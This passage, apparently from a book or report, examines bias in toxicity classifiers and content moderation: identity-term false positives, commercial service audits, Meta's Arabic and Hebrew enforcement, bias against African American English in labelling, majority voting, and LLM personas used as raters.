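The consequences also depend on how a platform uses the scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagine a website whose classifier gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If the site removes high-scoring comments, people will struggle to discuss gay life there. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word will appear sooner than others.

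### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. Early versions of their toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which some identity words turned up far more often in toxic comments than elsewhere. The last column below estimates how many of the comments containing each word were toxic, assuming that 9.6% of all training comments were, as in the test data:

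| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

On these rounded figures, the classifier was trained on roughly 370 toxic comments containing the word "gay" and only 270 harmless ones. Treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity was an easy way to reduce the total error. The classifier could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description, but it made too few mistakes on harmless comments for training to produce that distinction.

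To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. For each word, they added enough passages to make the share of toxic texts among those containing it match the average. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. By the same rough arithmetic, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 passages.

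They then compared three versions of the classifier, training each ten times. One used the original data, one included the chosen passages, and a control included 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The test consisted of 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". For each word, the researchers measured how far its error rates lay from the overall rates, and added up the differences:

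| | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Total difference in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The chosen passages cut the differences in false positives by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of identity words rather than from extra data alone. This is stronger evidence that unequal representation contributes to discrimination than a count of examples could give. However, much of the variation between words remained, and template sentences are far simpler than real arguments. The method also requires someone to choose which words to balance, 51 in this case, and it doesn't help groups whose names are missing from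 the list.

The cause is arguably historical as well. People use "gay" as an insult more than "heterosexual", and the labels may have reflected that hostility quite accurately. In that case, comments containing the word were more likely to be toxic, and balancing the data removed a true statistical association. There's a good case for removing it, because people who mention being gay would otherwise be penalized for other people's hostility. A text classifier can also usually use the rest of the sentence to judge whether a comment is toxic. The lender described earlier had a harder choice, since its borrowers' lack of savings did affect whether they could repay.

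### An audit of five commercial services

Jigsaw reported the problem in 2017, but commercial products still had it seven years later. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that websites can use to screen text: Perspective and the products of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries drawn from four collections of English text with roughly equal amounts of hateful and harmless material.

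Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or irony without using slurs. The services made these errors:

| | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
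| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more hate in SBIC than in HateXplain, which has short explicit posts, or ToxiGen, which consists largely of implicit statements written by a language model. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data, and the auditors obtained 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published. On the other three collections, Perspective's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83. A customer whose users express hatred indirectly would learn little from Jigsaw's reported AUCs.

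To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used the *pinned AUC*, a measure devised by Dixon and colleagues. It combines texts about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection, then measures how well the classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. The mixture is needed because a classifier can unfairly raise the score of every text about a group by the same amount and still rank those texts correctly among themselves. In Dixon and colleagues' invented example, a classifier scores all comments about short people too high. The ordinary AUC is 0.93 for comments about each group (short, average and tall people), but the pinned AUC is 0.79 for short people and 0.84 for the other two groups.

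These are the pinned AUCs for Civil Comments:

| Texts about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Black people | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Disabled people | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Jewish people | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Latino people | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
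| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective did worst on texts about LGBTQIA+ people. But on HateXplain, Amazon and OpenAI did best on that group, so an auditor who used only HateXplain could have reached the opposite conclusion. The most extreme result came from Google's service on ToxiGen. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

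These differences could arise because the texts about one group happen to be harder to judge. A second experiment avoided that problem by changing only the identity word in a sentence, for example replacing a minority group's name with the majority's. It used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. The average increase was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "gay" and related terms, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service showed the largest increases overall, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but only in harmless sentences. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

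Latino terms often produced lower scores than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services were trained on too few examples of abuse against Latino and Asian people, and they found that the services were more likely to miss hate against these groups. This would be the reverse of what happened to "gay". A word raises the score when harmless examples of it are scarce and lowers the score when abusive examples are scarce. The experiment provided almost no evidence about disabled people, because the templates left them out and HateXplain rarely mentioned them.

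The third experiment examined which words contributed to the services' errors. The researchers hid words in misclassified sentences and calculated each word's Shapley value, using the averaging method described earlier, to estimate its contribution to the score. Of the 50 words that contributed most to wrong flags by Google's service, 26 named an identity. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences go undetected. Two of the researchers also read 928 wrongly flagged sentences and 1,086 missed ones. Neutral statements that named a group accounted for 27% of the problems they recorded among Microsoft's wrong flags and 6% among Perspective's. Wrong flags also came from replies that argued against hate and from slurs that groups had reclaimed.

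### Why an outside audit can't find the source

With strong support from the word-swapping experiment, the audit shows that the services relied on identity words, but it can't show why. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a later paper from Jigsaw, lists three possible sources of the same pattern, though its metrics measure the skew regardless of source. The mix of people who use a site may have produced more hostile comments about some groups, the people labelling the comments may have been biased, or the developer may have selected an unusual sample for labelling. Any of these would give a harmless sentence about a gay man a high score, so an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which is responsible.

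Hartmann and colleagues think hateful sentences dominated the training examples containing "gay". This is plausible because public datasets show the same pattern. In HateXplain, for example, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences with neutral identity words as hate speech. But among the five companies, only Jigsaw discussed where its training data came from, and none gave outsiders the data or the means to retrain the classifier.

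A company can test whether a shortage of harmless examples causes wrong flags by repeating the experiment that Dixon and colleagues ran. It can add harmless examples about one group to one copy of the data, add the same number of random examples to a second copy, and compare the results. If only the first addition reduces wrong flags, harmless examples were too scarce. If neither does, the company should have people relabel a sample and then examine the cut-off. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75% of the hateful statements while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. With a lower cut-off, it would have caught more of the hateful statements without new examples.

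### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Examples in a language can be so scarce that a company has no classifier for it. In May 2021, during an outbreak of violence in Israel and Palestine, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent inquiry into bias, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2022) examined internal data and individual cases and interviewed staff and users.

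BSR found that Meta's systems wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and proactively detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta had a classifier for Arabic, which exposed Arabic speakers to more wrongful removals. It missed more violations in Hebrew, largely because it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis and had no Hebrew classifier, which left the targets of Hebrew abuse with less protection. Meta also missed some violations in Arabic and wrongly removed some Hebrew content.

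The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. BSR gave two reasons. Palestinian Arabic is less common, so the classifier would have had fewer examples of it. Human reviewers labeled those examples, and some may not have understood the dialect, so the labels were probably less reliable too. Collecting more posts and sending them to the same reviewers would have fixed only the shortage of examples.

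Some of the gap did not come from machine learning. Meta's rules against praising designated terrorist organisations, which partly reflect US law, affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza, and breaking them brought especially heavy penalties. A contractor's employee also added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list after finding the name of an armed group on a US government list. This hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

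BSR found no evidence that Meta had intended to discriminate. It also warned that nobody knew how often Arabic and Hebrew posts from the region broke the rules, so its comparison can't show how much of the difference in enforcement was justified. A random sample of posts in each language, labelled by people who speak the relevant dialect, would have supplied those rates.

Since November 2024, Meta has detected Arabic dialects and given priority to moderators likely to understand them, according to its last progress report on the review (Meta, 2025). The company expects fewer errors as a result but gives no error rates. Citing limited resources, it also decided to take no further action on a proposal to track how much hateful content attacks each protected group. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether Meta protects Jewish, Muslim and gay users equally well.

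### Languages with few examples

English has vast amounts of digital text and many labelled datasets, while many languages with millions of speakers have little of either. In *Lost in Translation* (2023), Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, examined how companies try to fill this gap with multilingual language models. These models learn from many languages at once and apply patterns from English to languages with less text. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that this can carry English assumptions into contexts where they don't fit, and that much of the text available in smaller languages is poor machine translation. A model may then handle translated English well but fail on text written by the language's own speakers.

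The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. This is more useful than a single worldwide figure, but it leaves out languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which many EU residents speak. The figures also depend on how a company finds its errors. Suppose it counts a removal as wrong only if the user appeals and wins:

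| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Wrongly removed and restored on appeal | 500 | 30 |
| Error rate calculated from appeals | 5% | 3% |

The classifier is three times as likely to be wrong when it removes a post in language B, but the published error rate for that language is lower because fewer of its speakers appeal. They may not understand the notice, or may expect nobody to read their reply. A company can avoid this distortion by rechecking a random sample of removals in each language.

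Even a perfect count of wrongful removals does not measure abuse that stays up. In 2021, for example, there was no Hebrew classifier, so no wrongful removals could have come from one. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced worldwide figures on "enforcement precision", which have the same limit because precision, also called positive predictive value, does not account for missed violations.

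### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI systems, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned for them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarised a Financial Times report.

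In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, relay Meta's claim that its new moderation models can work in 98% of the languages that people speak online. They think Meta's plan could bring significant benefits if it meets its goals. But a model that can process a language may still misjudge content in that language.

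Meta also says that in its tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that they should leave up, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts. Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 90% of decisions concern English posts and that human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language:

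| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 7,200 (8%) |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 (13% fewer) |

In this invented example, the average improves by exactly the amount Meta reports, while speakers of other languages face 50% more mistakes. To rule out such an outcome in practice, Meta would have to publish results by language, with wrongful removals and missed violations listed separately. Staff have also complained that the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

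The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise may reflect more mistakes, but it could also reflect more reports to the group or more accounts breaking the rules, so outside counts like these don't fill the gap. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that staff cuts will be most dangerous in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline. That is a reason to measure errors in those countries' languages first, since they may do more harm than errors in English.

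Meta trained the new models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If few reviewers understood a dialect, the models would have few reliable decisions about content in that dialect to learn from.

### Filters that make text scarcer

Developers usually filter the huge collections of web text used to train language models, aiming to remove abuse and pornography. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a toxicity classifier. Either can also discard harmless text by or about minorities, for the reasons already described, so every model that uses the filtered collection is trained on less of that text.

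Suppose a collection contains a million harmless pages, 10,000 of them about gay people, and the filter wrongly removes 40% of those 10,000 and 5% of the rest. The share of harmless pages about gay people falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and a developer who reuses the filtered collection can't recover the 4,000 lost pages. A model trained on that collection gets fewer examples of ordinary uses of the word "gay", so if somebody later turns it into a content classifier, it may flag those uses more often. If that classifier then filters the next collection, the loss could grow.

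There is good evidence that filtering training text can make some dialects and groups scarcer in it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text whose makers had dropped pages containing any word on a block list. The list removed about 42% of the pages that the researchers' software classed as African American English and about 6% of those it classed as white American English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods found in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination scarcer in the data. How much this worsens a later classifier is less certain, because developers can add examples later in training.

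One way to replace missing text is to have a language model write it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 generated statements, both toxic and harmless, balanced across groups. Classifiers trained on them became much better at recognising implicit hate. This could help where a platform has almost no labelled posts about a group, but the generated text reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Some models refuse to write certain kinds of abuse, which leaves the same gap in the new data, and others soften the expressions that a classifier needs to learn.

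Using a model to label real posts has a similar weakness. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many texts as abusive, possibly because their developers had trained them to be cautious. Some other models labelled too few. A developer who fills a gap this way should have speakers of the language or dialect check a sample of the results, including text that the filter removed.

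## Whose judgement the labels of a content classifier record

A content classifier learns from people's judgements of past posts. Someone who labels a comment "toxic" reports a reaction or applies a rule that leaves room for interpretation. If those judgements are harsher on one group, a classifier trained on them will usually be harsher on that group too, even if its training examples represent every group well.

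### Paid raters, moderators and users' reports

Labels come from three main sources. Researchers and companies pay people to score posts, often without telling them who wrote a post or what it was replying to. The other two sources are platforms' records of what their moderators removed and what their users reported.

Paid ratings depend on who takes the job. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that 48% of the people who labelled one large collection of English tweets lived in Venezuela, and that its makers did not consider whether this affected the results. How moderators are chosen also varies. On Reddit they may appoint themselves, as Binns and colleagues note, while Stack Exchange gives moderation powers to users with a good reputation.

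Reports depend on who dislikes a post enough to complain. In this invented example, two groups of users break the rules equally often, but hostile readers report many of group B's harmless posts. Moderators see only reported posts, and wrongly remove 10% of the harmless ones they see:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Of these, reported and removed | 50 | 50 |
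| Harmless posts reported | 99 (1%) | 495 (5%) |
| Harmless posts removed | about 10 | about 50 |
| Wrong removals, as a share of all removals | 17% | 50% |

The moderators treat both groups alike, but half of the group B posts they remove are removed wrongly. A classifier trained on these decisions would learn to flag harmless posts that resemble group B's. A random sample of all posts would reveal the problem, as it would for unchecked benefit claims.

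### Men's and women's ratings of Wikipedia comments

Binns and colleagues used the 100,000 Wikipedia comments described earlier to test how much it matters whose ratings a classifier learns from. About 56% of the paid raters said they were men and 29% said they were women.

Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.468 for women and 0.494 for men. Women also rated comments as slightly less toxic on average.

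To build each set of training data, the researchers drew ten ratings per comment at random and averaged them, allowing the same rating to come up more than once. Ten sets used only men's ratings, ten used only women's and ten used a mix, which gave 30 classifiers. The researchers then tested the classifiers on new comments and measured the share of toxic comments they found:

| | Comments toxic by women's ratings | Comments toxic by men's ratings |
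|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on men's ratings | 42% | 46% |
| Classifiers trained on women's ratings | 43% | 47% |

Both kinds of classifier reproduced men's judgements better than women's, and training on women's ratings hardly improved their match with women's judgements. Classifiers trained on mixed ratings found more of the toxic comments, whichever ratings the researchers tested them against.

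The classifiers produced more false negatives by women's standards, missing more of the comments that women considered toxic. They passed similar shares of harmless comments by women's and men's standards. The figures therefore don't support Binns and colleagues' description of the result as more false positives for women, which would mean that the classifiers more often flagged comments that women considered harmless.

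This may be partly because fewer women than men had rated each comment, so ten random draws from the women's ratings often repeated the same few people. Averages based on fewer people are noisier and harder for any classifier to predict. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because the data recorded it for enough raters, and they don't draw general conclusions about men and women.

### African American English

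The best-known evidence of unequal labels concerns African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example from Perspective in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, 95%.

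The researchers examined two collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled, using software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to have an "offensive" or "abusive" label. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
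|---|---|---|
| First collection: tweets wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second collection: tweets wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The wrong flags are shares of the tweets that raters had *not* given that label, so the classifiers were harsher on the dialect than the raters were. In the first collection, the classifier seemed to work better for African American English if judged by accuracy alone. Raters had called most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that called nearly all of them offensive usually agreed with the raters.

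Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections and applied them to new tweets. These are some of the results:

| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Flagged, African American English | Flagged, standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (24,783 tweets) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Paid workers (91,951 tweets) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers (20,360 tweets) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
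| Other researchers (16,849 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (6,909 tweets) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Even a classifier trained on activists' labels flagged tweets in the dialect almost twice as often. But these figures are selection rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the new tweets. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences in content could explain some of the gap. When they compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed.

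The way researchers collect tweets also contributes. Several of these collections began with a search for words from lists of hate terms, some of which are common in African American English. The first collection in the table therefore contains many tweets in the dialect, but too few ordinary ones.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues isolates the raters' part in this. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of paid raters. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

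| | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether raters themselves were offended. Since the tweets were identical, the information must have changed the labels. This result doesn't establish which labels were right. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A survey of the field, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), also warns that telling raters about an author's background can reinforce their prejudices.

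### Raters' beliefs

Choosing raters by race may not solve the problem. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. The researchers found the same in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts.

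Raters' beliefs mattered more, especially for posts that attacked Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call those posts racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were slightly more likely to call harmless posts in African American English racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, so beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. In the second study, conservative raters also found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

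A pool of raters with such beliefs can harm the same group in two ways, by missing attacks on its members and by labelling their ordinary speech toxic. Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot.

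### Do newer models have the same problem?

Jigsaw is phasing out Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models instead. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation on 300 posts containing slurs. Some posts used a *reclaimed slur*, a word that members of the group it once insulted now use to express pride or solidarity. No system agreed reliably with raters from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

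Reclaimed slurs can also account for much of a gap between groups that seems to have a broader cause. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared only matching statements, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups.

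Other recent tests found a penalty for the dialect itself. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested programs that detect emotion in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. Three African American speakers of the dialect judged the tweets written in it. A popular program wrongly detected anger in 60% of tweets in the dialect, compared with 25% of other tweets. Both the programs and raters from outside the group reacted more strongly to swear words than the three speakers did.

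A dialect gap can also arise when the labels are unbiased, because the training data contains too few examples of a dialect. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model translate the same image-generation prompts into five English dialects. One filter blocked 16% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32% in African American English. OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the other direction and caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in the dialect (27% instead of 30%). When the researchers retrained the first type of filter with equal numbers of examples from each dialect, the gap disappeared. Each translation had the same label as its original, so harsher labels can't have caused the gap in that experiment.

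African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, doubt that scarcity is the whole problem, because African American English is a variety of the language with the most data. The figures weaken that argument, since they show that a dialect can be rare within a common language. An auditor who finds a dialect gap therefore has to check both the labels and the number of examples.

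Human judgement also enters language models after their initial training. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use it to adjust the language model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting these preferences when the texts were in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* also describes research in which models trained on human feedback described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied their race. The feedback may have taught the models to be careful about named groups without changing how they react to dialect.

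### What majority voting does to a minority view

Several people usually rate each post, and developers often keep only the majority's answer. Suppose 20% of raters speak a certain dialect. Shown a typical harmless post in that dialect, 10% of the speakers and 70% of the other raters call it offensive. In the whole pool, 58% call it offensive. If a developer picks raters at random and takes a majority vote, such posts receive the label "offensive" this often:

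| Raters per post | Posts labelled offensive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 25 | 79% |
| 101 | 95% |

Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the labels more consistent but moves them further from the dialect speakers' view. Recruiting more dialect speakers would help. If they made up more than a third of the raters, the majority would call such posts harmless, and adding raters from this new pool would make that label more likely.

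A developer can also preserve the disagreement among raters. Training on the share who object, 58% here, at least records that these posts are disputed, though the share still depends on who is in the pool. A more thorough method trains a model to predict each rater's answers separately. The platform can then decide whose predicted answers count for each post, for instance by giving half the votes to speakers of the post's dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends considering models of individual raters and mentions a related idea called digital juries. Models of individual raters need many ratings from each person, as well as personal information that some may not want to give. If few speakers of a dialect take part, the model will again have too little data to predict their views well.

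Another option is to use only raters from the affected group, but they often disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had partly reclaimed. Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Interviews suggested that people's personal histories accounted for some of the disagreement. The researchers recruited only 21 raters, through networks for people working in AI, and deliberately did not train them.

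Chance and Chang tested newer models on the same 300 posts. The raters' low agreement makes those results harder to interpret, because no system can reliably match a community judgement when the community's raters barely agree. The models did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities, where raters also agreed least, so some of the apparent failure may come from unstable labels. A fairer test would compare each model's agreement with the raters to the raters' agreement with each other.

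### Language models as raters

Language models are cheaper than human raters, and a developer can instruct one to answer as a member of a particular group. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) gives examples of texts whose label changed when researchers assigned the model a different identity. GPT-4o, for instance, labelled one text hateful as a "Black" rater but not as a "not Black" rater.

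In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) tested whether assigned identities, or *personas*, make a model more accurate. They used 1,200 statements about six groups from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements described earlier. With a simple instruction such as "You are Black and a data annotator", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed these shares of the hateful statements:

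| Statements about | Persona from the group | Persona from outside it | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Mexicans | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Muslims | 59% | 61% | 48% |
| Jewish people | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| LGBTQ people | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 69% | 46% |

The model usually missed less hate when given a persona from the targeted group than when given an outsider's, but some differences were tiny. For Black people, the gap between 42% and 44% was only two statements. The model missed the least hate for every group in this test when it had no persona, although Gajewska and colleagues write that results without a persona typically fell between those for the two kinds of persona. Without a persona, it also wrongly flagged more harmless statements about four of the groups, most of all Jewish people (17%, compared with 9% for the Jewish persona).

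The researchers also gave the model detailed life stories based on Wikipedia searches. Compared with using no persona, the life story of someone from the targeted group improved a combined measure of both kinds of error for four groups, but not for Muslims or Jewish people. For statements about Black people and Mexicans, an outsider's life story worked better than an insider's.

None of this shows that a persona judges as real members of the group would. The labels used as correct answers came from ordinary paid workers, so a persona that reproduced a minority's different view would have counted as wrong. A persona also gives one answer where real members of the group may disagree with each other. A developer who wants to use personas should first compare their answers with ratings from several people in each group.

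### Can a label be biased if there is no correct answer?

Any claim of label bias, including those based on this evidence, needs a stated standard. If offence is a matter of opinion, there is no true answer for a label to depart from, and calling labels "biased" without such a standard only means that someone else would have chosen differently. But a platform has to adopt some standard to remove anything, and people can check its labels against that.

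Suppose paid raters label 100 posts in a dialect and 100 other posts, and catch every post that breaks the platform's written rule against attacking people:

| | Posts in the dialect | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled offensive | 30 | 15 |
| Break the written rule | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongly labelled, judged by the rule | 20 | 5 |

The labels are biased against the dialect when judged by the written rule. But if the platform aims to remove whatever most of its users find offensive, and the raters resemble those users, the same labels may be correct. Better labelling would then not help speakers of the dialect, so they would have to object to the platform's aim.

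Raters labelled the data for OpenAI's moderation tool under a written standard. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides content into categories and subcategories with detailed instructions. For example, neutrally mentioning a group does not count as hateful, nor does quoting hate speech in order to comment on it. Raters and internal auditors met regularly to discuss disputed cases, and the team then revised the instructions. To find mistakes, the team also trained one model on each half of the data and had it score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the posts where the model's prediction did not match the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, raters relabelled all the posts with a mismatch.

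Such a process makes labels more consistent but treats the auditors' reading of the rules as correct. If auditors and raters misunderstand a dialect in the same way, their labels will agree and still be wrong. *Annotators with Attitudes* notes that some datasets show bias against African American English even though their raters worked from detailed definitions. OpenAI's team measured agreement separately for each category of content. A platform could do the same for each dialect, with auditors who speak it.

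Stating a standard also doesn't settle whose standard it should be. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) defines harm explicitly but relies on gender-queer raters to apply the definition to slurs about people like themselves. Binns and colleagues think no formula can determine how far a classifier should reflect each viewpoint. Some communities may legitimately want stricter rules than others. If a platform wants people with different norms to take part, Binns and colleagues suggest finding out why a minority leaves. If its members leave because moderators remove their posts, the platform should reduce false positives, and if they leave because of other people's abuse, it should reduce false negatives.

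Standards also change. A classifier trained on old labels keeps applying the raters' judgements from that time, even after a community has reclaimed a word or come to see a once-common joke as an insult. A platform can check for this by asking current users to relabel a sample of old posts.

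## Rules, cut-offs and prompts in content classification

Even with plenty of examples in every dialect and carefully chosen raters, a platform must decide what to remove, how high a confidence score to require, and how much of each post its software processes. Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier of toxic speech would affect groups unequally, because it would apply one definition of offence over others.

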